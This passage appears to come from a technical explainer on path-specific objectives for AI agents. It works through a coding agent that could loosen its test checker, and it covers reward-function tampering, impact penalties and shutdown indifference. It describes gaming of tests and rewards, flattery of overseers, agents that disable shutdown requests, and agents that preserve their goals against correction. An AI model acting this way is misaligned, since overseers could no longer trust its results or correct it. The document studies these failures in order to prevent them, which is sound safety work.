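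A comment on that post shows why it matters that Pearl's two runs share the same background conditions. An AI sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody will press a button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips are valuable only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't, so the AI should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. Taylor's formula instead treats the button as having a one-half chance of being pressed, regardless of which side the AI saw. The AI therefore ignores the coin and always makes the product that is worth more when it has value. In Pearl's calculation, the coin is a background condition and lands the same way in both runs. An AI that sees heads knows the button will be pressed in the comparison run too, so it makes a paperclip.

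### Why the agent has no control incentive

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world at each step into a delicate part *Z* and a robust part *S*, which contains everything else. They cut the arrow from the action to *Z* and, from the moment of the decision onwards, the arrows from *S* to *Z*, because the action could otherwise still affect *Z* through *S*. In the coding example, if developers cut only the arrow from Action 1 to Log, the action still changes the first reward, the log still stores that reward, and the later weights still depend on it. The developers therefore also have to cut the arrow from Reward 1 to Log.

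The arrows out of *Z* stay in place, and the agent can still observe *Z*. So delicate variables still affect rewards and inform the agent's actions.

Proposition 1 of their paper states what remains after these cuts. Up to a constant that is the same for every action, the objective equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

This is the ordinary return from action *a*, except that the delicate variables have the values they would have had under the default action. The constant that Pearl's fourth step subtracts is the utility of the default action, and it doesn't change which action is best.

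The agent also has no control incentive over *Z*, by the same proposition. In $G'$, no directed path leads from the action to any delicate variable, so by the graphical test from *Agent Incentives*, no model with that graph can contain a control incentive over *Z*. The path-specific effect is by definition the total effect in the modified model, so an agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is also optimal for ordinary return in the modified model. A control incentive is defined relative to the model in which the agent's policy is optimal, which for this agent is the modified model. The agent therefore has no control incentive over *Z*, even though it can influence *Z* in the real environment as easily as before.

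Carey and colleagues note in a footnote that a control incentive on a variable amounts to a nonzero average effect, in Pearl's sense, on utility through that variable. A path-specific objective removes exactly those effects from the sum, so it also removes the incentive.

The proof assumes an agent that maximises the objective. It does not show that training produces such an agent, and it does not rule out side effects on *Z*.

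### Three objectives for the coding agent

We take doing nothing as the comparison case and block every arrow into the checker, the overseer's opinion and the log. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that neither the opinion nor the training update would change the second grade, so the only blocked arrow that affects the numbers is the one from Action 1 to Checker 2.

The effect of loosening the checker is the total reward in the mixed run minus the total in the comparison run. In the comparison run, the agent does nothing, the tests stay intact, and the reward with the old code is 0.3 in each of the two episodes, for a total of 0.6. In the mixed run, the agent makes its modest fix and edits the tests. The fix acts through the allowed path, so the first episode's reward is 0.6. The edit would act through the blocked arrow, so the second episode uses the intact tests from the comparison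 run, and its reward is 0.3. The total is 0.9, so the effect is 0.3.

The refactor and the quick patch don't touch the tests, so their mixed runs are the same as their real ones. The refactor totals 1.5, which is 0.9 more than doing nothing, and the patch totals 1.1, which is 0.5 more.

| Action in episode 1 | Both rewards | First reward only | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
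| Quick patch | 1.1 | **0.8** | 0.5 |
| Lasting refactor | 1.5 | 0.6 | **0.9** |
| Loosen the checker | **1.6** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With both rewards counted, the agent loosens the checker, although 0.7 of its 1.6 comes from tests that accept anything.

Counting only the first reward stops this, but makes the agent prefer the quick patch to the refactor. It also gives the refactor and the loosened checker the same score, 0.6, because they differ only in the episode it leaves out. If the patch were not available, the objective would not favour the honest refactor over the loosened checker.

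Under the path-specific objective, the refactor scores much higher than loosening the tests. The objective can count the second episode's grade because it removes the part that comes from tampering. The margin doesn't depend on how much reward tampering would bring. If loose tests gave a reward of 100 in the second episode, loosening would have an even larger lead in ordinary return, but its path-specific value would still be 0.3. The agent also regains an incentive to leave good code for the second episode, which it lacked when both rewards counted and the tests could be edited.

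Two variations show the limits of this result. Suppose first that the agent could both refactor the code and loosen the tests with no extra time or effort. The combined action has a path-specific value of 0.9, the same as the refactor alone, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. In the original example, loosening the tests scores lower because it takes time that the agent could spend on the code. Even a little extra time or effort would break the tie, but without any, the choice depends on incidental details of training.

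In the second variation, the agent can upgrade a shared library while refactoring. The upgrade improves the code enough to earn 0.65 in the first episode instead of 0.6, but it also breaks the test suite, which uses the same library. The path-specific value is now 0.65 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.95, so the agent upgrades the library and breaks the tests. The objective neither rewards nor penalizes the agent for the broken tests. Developers who expect such damage need another safeguard, such as restoring the tests from a clean copy before each episode.

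### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues ran the calculation in their ice-cream simulation, where barging means pushing the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1, run ends | 1, run ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10, run ends |
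| Push the person | 0, person lands in the river | Nothing happens |

The researchers used the simplest version of the objective, which evaluates each decision with the person held at their current position. If the person is on the short path, that path is worth 0 and the long path is worth 1, so the agent takes the long path. Pushing the person doesn't help, because the objective still treats them as being on the short path.

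The researchers scored the agents on three measures: the ordinary return, the path-specific return, and a corrected return that subtracts 11 for each push. The corrected return was the standard for judging the agents' behavior, and the agents never saw it. The researchers could write it down only because this world is so simple.

| Agent | What it did | Ordinary return | Path-specific return | Corrected return |
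|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushed, then took the short path | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Took the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 0.1 chance of a random action at each step | Took the long path, or the short path if the person was already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent scores ten times worse than its rival on the ordinary return. Farquhar and colleagues stress that this is not a fault, because the method is for cases where the reward leaves out something people care about. But a company comparing agents by measured reward would choose the one that pushes people into rivers. The coding agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the refactor earns 1.5 and tampering earns 1.6.

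The run with random actions shows how the agent behaves after an accident. The ordinary and corrected returns differ by 0.53, and each push carries a penalty of 11, so the agent must have pushed the person about once in twenty runs. After a push, it took the short path and collected 10. An agent that still took the long path after an accidental push would have averaged about 0.5 on the corrected return, because it would have incurred the penalty without collecting the 10.

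Training must produce this behaviour without teaching the agent to push. After an accidental push, the run ends with a reward of 10, so a method that reinforced everything the agent did in that run would reinforce the push too. The 10 must count towards the decision to take the short path, which the agent made when the person was already in the river, and not towards the push. The objective separates the two because it evaluates each decision afresh.

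The experiment is modest evidence because the researchers knew the complete graph, the world has two states, and the outcome follows from the payoffs. It confirms how the objective ranks actions, but it can't show that a large neural network would learn to behave this way.

### Indifference compared with a fixed variable

In the barging example, the path-specific agent gains nothing from where the person ends up, so it neither stops them from walking away nor pulls them out if they fall in by themselves. An agent under a rule that the person must stay where they are would have reason to do both, so the barging result shouldn't be read as that rule.

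Pearl draws the same distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, the manufacturer has to switch off the path from the drug to headaches and leave their other causes in place. Setting every patient's headache to zero gives the wrong answer, because people would still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for those.

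The two approaches can give different answers for the same patient. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for them only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, but it does have one if we fix aspirin at one tablet. Pearl calls the first a natural effect and the second a controlled effect. Path-specific objectives use natural values, although the barging experiment approximates them with the current state.

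Suppose a colleague is due to tighten the tests in the coding agent's checker between the two episodes. The colleague would do this even if the agent did nothing, so the comparison run includes the tighter tests, and the objective uses them to grade the second episode. The agent does best by writing code that passes the tighter tests, and it has no reason to hurry or obstruct the colleague. An agent instructed to keep the checker exactly as it is would have a reason to block the colleague's work.

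### Indifference compared with a penalty on change

Developers can also charge the agent for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward with such an impact penalty as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

where *r* is the task reward, *d* measures how far the state of the world is from a baseline state $s'$, and β sets the price of that deviation. They want an agent that walks around a vase when the shortest route would break it, but still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette. Walking through the vase saves only a little time, so a moderate penalty outweighs it. The reward for the omelette is large enough to cover the penalty for the eggs.

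If a changed checker counts as a deviation of 1, a penalty with any β above 0.1 makes the coding agent prefer the refactor to the loosened tests. The path-specific objective has no β to tune, whereas the penalty works only if β exceeds the extra reward from tampering, and developers may not know how large that is. If the loosened tests earned another 0.5, for example, β would have to exceed 0.6.

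Penalties also create their own incentives, which depend on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner while the agent has to reach an unrelated goal square. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8. When the baseline was the starting state, the score fell to 0 under two of the three measures of deviation. Those agents took the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating it, because its loss would have been a change from the starting state.

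An inaction baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, solves that problem because the diner eats the sushi in both cases. But it caused a different problem in a second environment, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The agent scored 0.98 with no penalty, but 0 with several versions of the penalty that used the inaction baseline. In those cases, it took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back. It did this because the vase breaks in the baseline, so the penalty counts a rescued vase as a deviation at every later step.

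A third baseline fixed both problems. It compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the agent is penalized once for each change. With this baseline, two of the deviation measures performed well in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where the agent must avoid pushing a box into a corner.

An impact measure leaves the control incentive in place even when its baseline is well chosen, because its penalty is part of the agent's utility and depends on the protected variable. A path therefore still leads from the action through that variable to utility. Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence".

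One clear advantage of penalties is that they discourage careless damage. With a high enough β, the penalized coding agent would leave the shared library alone, while the path-specific agent upgrades it and breaks the tests. Developers could combine the two methods, but Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn that the penalty would bring back some of its bad incentives.

### Preparing for an event without trying to cause it

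Work on shutting down AI systems shows that an agent indifferent to a variable may still take account of it, depending on the values that the calculation feeds into the blocked path. *Human Control* (2023) compares two proposals for an agent that a person may tell to stop. In one, called utility indifference, the agent receives a compensating reward so that it neither seeks nor avoids the instruction. In effect, the agent plans its early actions as if the instruction will never come. It makes no preparations for stopping, and it may build other programs that won't stop when told to.

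The other proposal, causal indifference, has the agent maximise

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)\right] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)\right],$$

where *H* is the person's instruction, with 1 for "continue" and 0 for "stop", $R^N$ is the reward for the normal task and $R^S$ is the reward for shutting down. *Human Control* describes this as a special case of a path-specific objective, with the path from the agent's first decision to the instruction blocked. The agent has to do well in both cases but can't gain by making either one more likely. It therefore avoids building programs that would refuse to stop, since these would cost it reward in the second term.

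For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to compute the objective with several versions of the later checker, some stricter than today's. The agent would then benefit from writing code that holds up under any of them, and would still gain nothing by choosing which one is used.

Both shutdown proposals also rely on the assumption that an agent with no stake in the shutdown instruction will leave the person able to judge when to give it. *Human Control* includes examples where the guarantee fails for each proposal.

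## Choosing and estimating the comparison case

A path-specific objective grades the coding agent's second episode with tests from a comparison run that never takes place. Developers have to decide how the agent behaves in that run, then estimate the value each blocked variable would take. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that would restore the path that developers removed from the graph.

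Developers can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose they use whatever tests they find at the start of episode 2, unless a scanner reports tampering. The scanner's report depends on what the agent did, so an edit too subtle for the scanner to detect would earn reward. Taking a snapshot of the tests at the end of episode 1 instead of the beginning has the same flaw, because the snapshot would include any edits the agent made during the episode.

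The estimate should also not depend on the agent's current policy, because the usual proofs that reinforcement learning converges assume that the objective stays fixed during training. Also, if the agent had learned to flatter its overseer and developers built the comparison run from its latest behaviour, a flattered overseer would become the baseline.

### Three ways to fill in a blocked variable

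Write *z* for the blocked variable, *s* for the rest of the state and $\bar z$ for the value that goes into the calculation, *n* steps after the decision at time *t*. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for it:

- Simulate a trusted default policy $\bar\pi$ and take the value that results, $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$.
- Write down a rule $\hat p$ for how the variable normally evolves, and draw $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$.
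- Freeze the variable at its present value, $\bar z = z_t$.

They consider the simulated policy the most principled choice, and the other two to be heuristics for when nobody can simulate the whole system. All three remove the control incentive. Drawing $\bar z$ from what happens under the agent's real behaviour instead would result in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared the options in a simulation of their content recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users in the simulation grow fonder of whatever the system shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst, and the researchers varied how that score treats users' tastes. The frozen version scored recommenders as though users' tastes had not changed since the start. The simulated policy recommended articles at random, and the rule slightly strengthened each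 user's preference for their favourite topic at every step.

All three versions slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with the simulated policy slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy fell very little, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes in this simulation change at only about a tenth of the rate set for loyalty, which probably makes the frozen version look better than it is. The researchers could also read tastes directly from the program, which nobody can do with a real user.

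### The checker, the overseer and the later weights

For the coding agent, the options come to something like this:

| Blocked variable | Trusted default policy | Rule for normal change | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Run a trusted agent on a copy of the repository and keep the resulting tests | Today's tests plus changes already on the team's schedule | Today's tests |
| Overseer's opinion | Show the trusted agent's record to a fresh copy of the overseer | Trust that grows at the usual pace | The opinion before the episode |
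| Later weights | Train a second copy of the model on the trusted agent's record | A forecast based on earlier updates | The current weights |

Freezing the checker works well until somebody changes the tests for good reasons. Suppose the team has long planned to add tests for empty inputs between the two episodes. Suppose also that the refactor from the running example, which earns 0.9 in the second episode on the old tests, earns only 0.5 on the new ones. A more careful refactor takes longer, so it earns 0.5 in the first episode, but it earns 0.85 in the second on either set of tests.

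With the checker frozen, the ordinary refactor scores 1.5 and the careful refactor 1.35. If the comparison run includes the upgrade, the careful refactor still scores 1.35, but the ordinary one drops to 1.1. Freezing the checker gives the agent no reason to obstruct the upgrade, but it trains the agent to write code for tests that the team is about to replace.

If the team instead adds the tests because the agent reported a gap, the upgrade is an effect of the agent's action, so the comparison run must leave it out.

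Doing nothing can be a poor default because of how it affects the overseer's opinion. An overseer who reads the record of an idle agent may well become suspicious and check the next job harder. The objective would then grade every action as if a suspicious overseer were going to review the later work. An older, trusted model doing ordinary work gives a more sensible comparison. If the overseer is itself a model, a fresh copy can read the trusted model's record, but a human who has already read about the agent's first episode can't go back to not knowing about it. The easiest solution is to have someone who never saw the first episode grade the second, which amounts to holding the overseer's opinion fixed. This also discards whatever the overseer legitimately learned, such as which kinds of code the agent tends to get wrong.

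For the later weights, the principled option requires a second training run for every action being judged, which is infeasible at scale. Freezing the weights is easy, because the current agent can attempt the second task. But this measures lasting work by how useful it is to an agent that has learned nothing since. The agent would get too much reward for a note about a bug in the date parser, for example, if the updated agent would have known about the bug anyway.

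### Why experiments are not enough

Freezing is crude, but developers can measure the result by installing the saved tests, letting the agent act and recording the reward. The simulated policy instead requires the value that the checker would naturally have had in the same circumstances if the agent had acted differently.

Measuring that directly would take two runs of the same episode. Developers would first have the agent take the default action and record the resulting tests, then have it take the action being judged and install the recorded tests. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that this is usually impossible with patients, because someone who has received one treatment can't start over with the other. Bareinboim and colleagues place such questions one layer above questions about the effects of interventions.

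Averages can sometimes stand in for the missing second run. Suppose the only blocked arrow is the one from Action 1 to Checker 2. Writing $C$ for the checker, $a$ for the action and $\bar a$ for the default, the expected second reward in the mixed run is

$$\sum_c \mathbb{E}\left[R_2 \mid \mathrm{do}(a,\,C=c)\right]\,P\left(C=c \mid \mathrm{do}(\bar a)\right).$$

Developers could run an experiment to get each term. Suppose a colleague tightens the tests in half of the comparison runs, and refactored code passes 90% of the time on the current tests and 70% on the tightened ones. The expected pass rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8.

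The formula assumes cross-world independence, which means that the checker the default action would have left behind carries no information about how the agent's real code would do on a given set of tests. The assumption fails if the colleague tends to tighten the tests specifically on repositories where refactoring goes badly. Experiments can reveal only some of these failures.

Robins and colleagues illustrate the undetectable kind with two imaginary studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that damages some patients' sight. The first is a trial that assigns the drug at random and provides a clinic to treat the side effect. In the second, people choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. People who accept medical care more readily are more likely to use the clinic in the first study and to choose the drug in the second.

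Within either study, this trait does not distort the comparison between people who took the drug and people who didn't. In the trial it doesn't affect who gets the drug, and outside the trial it affects sight only through the drug. But the formula gives the wrong answer for how people would fare with the clinic available if they took the drug only when they would have chosen it without the clinic, because the trait affects both that choice and their sight when the clinic is available. Randomly assigning both the study and the drug would not reveal the error.

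### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects are out of reach of experiments even when every variable has its own independent noise. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out exactly when this happens. A path counts as blocked if at least one of its arrows is blocked. Experiments cannot determine the effect of *X* on *Y* if there is some variable *W*, other than *X*, with all of the following:

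- an unblocked directed path from *X* to *W*
- an unblocked directed path from *W* to *Y*
- a blocked directed path from *W* to *Y*.

If there is no such *W* and the noise terms are independent, experiments can determine the effect. Avin and colleagues call *W* a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to take one value along one path and a different value along the other.

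One example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know the drug's effect on survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without the drug. We would then have to include pneumonia's direct effect on survival but exclude its effect through antibiotics, and no experiment can determine the result. Holding painkiller use fixed in the same way avoids this problem, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

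Farquhar and colleagues restate the criterion with an extra negation, saying that an effect can't be measured if and only if there is *no* such variable. They evidently meant the original version, because they then give the non-delicate part of the state, one step after the action, as an example of such a variable. They conclude that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step.

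The repository is a recanting witness in the running example. The path Action 1 → Code 1 → Code 2 → Reward 2 is allowed, but Code 1 is also on a blocked path, which runs from it through Reward 1, the log, the later weights and the later action to Reward 2. If the overseer reads the code, a shorter blocked path also runs from Code 1 through Opinion to Reward 2.

A simplified version of Avin and colleagues' counterexample shows what goes wrong. Suppose three types of job are equally common and nobody can tell them apart in advance. The table gives two hypotheses about whether the code ends up good or bad.

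| Job type | Hypothesis 1: refactor / no refactor | Hypothesis 2: refactor / no refactor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bad / good | Good / good |
| B | Good / bad | Good / bad |
| C | Good / bad | Bad / bad |

Under both hypotheses, the code is good two thirds of the time with the refactor and one third of the time without it. The overseer forms a favourable opinion after reading good code, and the second reward is 1 if the code is good or the opinion is favourable, and 0 otherwise. Every experiment that tries each job in only one way gives the same results under both hypotheses.

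In the mixed run, the code is what the refactor produces, while the opinion is based on the code that would have existed without the refactor. Under hypothesis 1, one of the two is always good, so the reward is always 1. Under hypothesis 2, both are bad for jobs of type C, so the average reward is 2/3. Subtracting the 1/3 that the agent earns without refactoring gives an effect of 2/3 under hypothesis 1 and 1/3 under hypothesis 2. Even with unlimited data from every such experiment, developers would still not know which hypothesis is right.

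### What makes estimation possible

A simulator avoids the problem because developers can run the same job twice, restoring the repository, reusing the same random seeds and changing only the action. They then learn how each job turns out under each action, which is the information that separates the two hypotheses. They need to reuse the seeds because, if the comparison run used fresh randomness, the chance that both versions of the code were bad would come out as 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 and the reward as 7/9, which is wrong under either hypothesis.

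A coding agent's sandbox is already close to a simulator, so the obstacle is smaller there than in medicine. It remains when an episode involves people, live services or anything else developers can't reset.

Stronger assumptions about the functions can also help. Avin and colleagues note that in a linear model, the effect along a path can be estimated despite a recanting witness, because it is the product of the coefficients on the path's arrows. In the earlier example with four variables, the effect of 2 along the chosen path is the product 1 × 1 × 2, and an experiment can measure each factor. Linearity is a poor assumption for test suites, since a loosened test makes the quality of the code irrelevant, and a linear model cannot represent that interaction.

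Developers who don't want to assume so much can settle for bounds. In the example with three job types, the share of jobs where both versions are bad must lie between 0 and 1/3, so the mixed reward lies between 2/3 and 1. The two hypotheses give the two endpoints. Robins and colleagues give the tightest possible bounds for a yes-or-no outcome and a single yes-or-no blocked variable, without assuming cross-world independence. For the tightened tests, these bounds allow any pass rate from 0.6 to 1.0, while the formula gives 0.8. A range that wide will often be too wide to determine which of two actions is better.

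Robins and colleagues prefer to change the question so that an experiment can answer it. Suppose researchers want to know how smoking affects the risk of heart attack other than by raising blood pressure. They can split smoking into two parts, nicotine and everything else in the cigarette, instead of imagining a smoker with a non-smoker's blood pressure. If nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and the other components don't affect blood pressure, then the effect they want is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. Data from ordinary smokers and people who quit may be enough to predict that effect. Once nicotine-free cigarettes go on sale, researchers can test the prediction in a trial.

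This approach suits software well because the coding agent's action is a set of file changes. Developers can apply its changes to the code, discard its changes to the tests, and actually run the second episode. For the agent that loosens the checker, this gives the same value as the path-specific objective, 0.3, without anyone having to reason about an imaginary checker.

The split works only if the two parts act separately. In the earlier case where upgrading a shared library breaks the tests, a change to the code also affects the checker. Developers would have to run the tests with their own copy of the old library to restore the separation. The recanting repository has to be split differently, because the agent produces only one version of the code. But files are easy to copy, so the tests can run on the new version while the overseer reads the old one.

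### Counterfactual credit for language-model agents

Several methods from 2026 train language-model agents by comparing what the agent did with something it could have done. Most of them estimate the whole effect of an action, rather than its effect along particular paths. An appendix to *DeltaTrace* (2026) shows this for a reference action drawn from the agent's own policy, with the later policy held fixed. The average difference in return is then the ordinary advantage, the standard measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average, and it includes all reward from tampering.

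*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar comparison to teams. One agent, the Thinker, prepares material for another, the Solver. The Thinker's credit is the reward they earn together minus the reward the Solver earns alone. The Solver's solo reward does not depend on the Thinker's actions, so it satisfies Farquhar and colleagues' rule for comparison values.

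Subtracting such a value from every action's reward makes training less noisy but doesn't change how the actions rank. If developers subtract 0.6 from every action in the coding example, loosening the checker still comes first, with 1.0 to the refactor's 0.9. A path-specific objective does change the ranking, because it substitutes the intact tests when calculating the second reward.

The most careful of these methods comes from Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*. Meng takes a step in an agent's run, such as a search or a tool call, and makes a changed version by deleting it, paraphrasing it, swapping its evidence or altering the tool's output. A frozen copy of the agent then finishes the task from both versions, and the credit is the difference in final success as judged by a verifier. Writing μ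 for the frozen policy, *h* for the history so far, *Y* for final success and *a′* for the changed step, the credit is

$$\Delta^{\mu}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[Y\mid h,a\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[Y\mid h,a'\right].$$

Replaying every step would take too much computation, so Meng replays up to eight steps per run and estimates the credit using a trained predictor with statistical corrections. The estimate relies on several assumptions, including that the history records everything that influenced both the choice of step and the outcome.

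On a mix of document, simulation and web tasks, the method succeeded 78.9% of the time, with a measured reward hacking rate of 3.9%. A baseline that learned a non-causal reward from the same replays and verifier labels succeeded 75.4% of the time, with a hacking rate of 7.2%. Meng also imposed explicit limits on tampering, skipped verification and similar behaviour, and these reduced hacking more than the causal credit did. Hacking rose to 12.9% without the limits, but only to 8.8% when the limits stayed and the credit was removed from the reward.

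The credit has no blocked path, so a step that corrupts the verifier and raises *Y* earns more credit. Meng explicitly does not claim to recover a path-specific effect under the policy as it changes during training. The frozen copy, which Meng refreshes every 200 updates, shows how useful a step is to a recent version of the agent, but a later version might use the same step quite differently. The method also depends on a reliable verifier. When Meng corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the share of answers on one benchmark that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 37% to 30%.

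Restoring the starting point exactly is hard. Meng warns that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a faithful emulator. The language model may not return to the same state either. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that giving a model the same text again produces slightly different internal numbers, because rounding depends on how the hardware groups the calculations. Methods that replay from text usually assume these differences average out. Shared random seeds alone therefore don't guarantee that two runs differ only in the agent's action.

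### Tracing one training record

To estimate the later weights without a second training run, developers need to know how much one episode's record changed those weights. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) studies this problem for learners that generate their own training data. A record changes such a learner at the next update, and the learner then collects different data, which changes it again.

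Developers can remove a record's contribution and replay the rest of the old log, or they can let the altered learner collect new data. Rege proves that, for a small change in the record's weight, the two answers are related by

$$I_{\text{intervention}} = \mathbb{E}\left[I_{\text{replay}}\right] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c),$$

where *c* ranges over possible sequences of later data, $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of *c* changes with the record's weight, and *F*(*c*) scores the final model that *c* would produce. Replaying the old log leaves out the second term.

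Replays contain no information about how the environment reacts to a changed learner, and this omission can reverse the sign of a record's estimated influence. Rege constructs a two-round problem in which a learner chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Replay gives a record in this problem a negative influence, while new data gives it a positive one. More replays don't fix this, because even someone who knew the probability of every possible log, and how the learner would respond to each, could not in general work out the true influence.

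If the learner affects later data only through its actions, developers can estimate the comparison case from the old log alone. They reweight each logged sequence by how much more or less likely the altered policy would have been to choose its actions. This works only if the old policy sometimes chose the actions that the altered policy would choose. A coding agent would affect later data in another way if its training system picked new tasks according to the agent's ability, by a rule that the developers didn't know. The gap between replay and new data shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that no action becomes almost certain or almost impossible, so replay may be good enough when updates are small.

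If only one update separates the episodes, the problem hardly arises, because developers can run that update without the record and check the resulting weights. Over a long training run, Rege's method would help to estimate the comparison weights, but it would not by itself give a path-specific effect. It measures a record's whole effect on the final model, whether the agent learned from it to write better code or to please its grader. It also starts from an existing record, whereas the objective needs the weights that would have followed if the agent had acted differently and the training system had logged a different record.

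## Removing the incentive to influence the reward function and its updates

An agent that can't interfere with its tests may still be able to change how its developers reward it. It might alter the program that computes the reward, or steer the feedback that developers use to revise that program. Both are reward tampering, which means gaining reward by inappropriately influencing the process that produces it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues add the reward function to the causal graph as a variable that both the agent and the user can change, then ask which agent designs have a control incentive on it.

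### A reward function that can change

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, where the reward function starts out rewarding rocks although the user wants diamonds, two settings determine the reward at step *t*. Each is either +1 or −1:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Crossing the user's square sets them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and two other squares each flip one setting.

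At step *t*, the world is in state $S_t$ and the settings in force are $\Theta_t$. A standard agent maximises the sum of the rewards $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. The path Action 1 → $\Theta_2$ → Reward 2 makes a control incentive on the settings possible, and in this world the agent has one. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the reward per step is 0 under the correct settings and 2 when both settings are +1, so the standard agent tampers with them.

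### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 designed agents that could rewrite their own source code. At step *k*, such an agent scores its plans with the reward function it has at step *k*:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Changing a setting no longer raises a plan's score, because the new setting isn't used to score it. The agent also can't influence $\Theta_k$, because that value is already set when the agent acts.

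This agent may undo its own earlier actions. It can push rocks into the goal area, cross the user's square, and then push the same rocks out again over the next few steps. How it treats the user depends on whether it accounts for these reversals when it plans.

A change-considering agent (Everitt and colleagues call it TI-considering, for "time-inconsistency") takes changes to its reward function into account. It predicts that after a correction it would stop collecting rocks, which is bad by its present reward function. The graph contains the path Action 1 → $\Theta_2$ → Action 2 → State 3 → Reward 3, with Reward 3 computed from the original settings. The agent therefore keeps away from the user and from the squares that flip the settings, and goes on collecting rocks. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will tend to preserve their goals for this reason.

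A change-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions using its present reward function. No path leads from $\Theta_2$ to its utility, so it does not resist or seek correction. In the grid world, the user stands on the direct route to the rocks. The agent crosses the user's square, which changes its settings, and then gathers diamonds as intended.

This good outcome depends partly on the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would never visit them and would collect rocks. If a square that flips a setting lay on its shortest route, the agent would walk over it. Developers who mainly fear accidental changes to the reward function might prefer the change-considering agent, but the change-ignoring agent is the better choice if they want to be able to correct the reward function.

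### Three assumptions

These results assume that certain arrows are absent from the graph. Everitt and colleagues state this as three assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

- **Private:** the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read it. An agent might rewrite its reward function to convince a potential partner that it will cooperate.
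- **Uninformative:** the reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop. This fails if the user's reaction to a changed reward function would teach the agent something useful, because a change-considering agent may then make a change just to see the reaction.
- **State-based:** the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force later. This fails if developers add a bonus for accepting corrections, since the agent can then earn more by provoking them.

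The change-ignoring agent needs only the private and state-based assumptions. It plans as if it would never see the later reward functions, so it expects to learn nothing from them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example of the last failure, treating shutdown as an extreme kind of goal update. To reach its target, an agent must cross a square that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If developers penalise the agent for refusing requests, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for complying, it goes back and forth over the square until a request arrives.

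### When the change is a training update

In the grid world, a correction changes two numbers that the agent uses for planning. A language-model agent usually has no explicit reward function to use when it acts, and a training update changes its weights instead. For this agent, ignoring later changes means valuing its current action as if its weights would stay the same for every later action.

The agent's forecasts can then be wrong. Suppose the coding agent's checker is locked, and the agent can start moving the repository to a new database in the first episode. The move earns 0.6 immediately and 1.0 in the second episode if the agent finishes it, for a total of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for the refactor. But the developers are training the agent to leave databases alone, so after the update it will abandon the half-finished move and earn only 0.2 in the second episode, for a total of 0.8.

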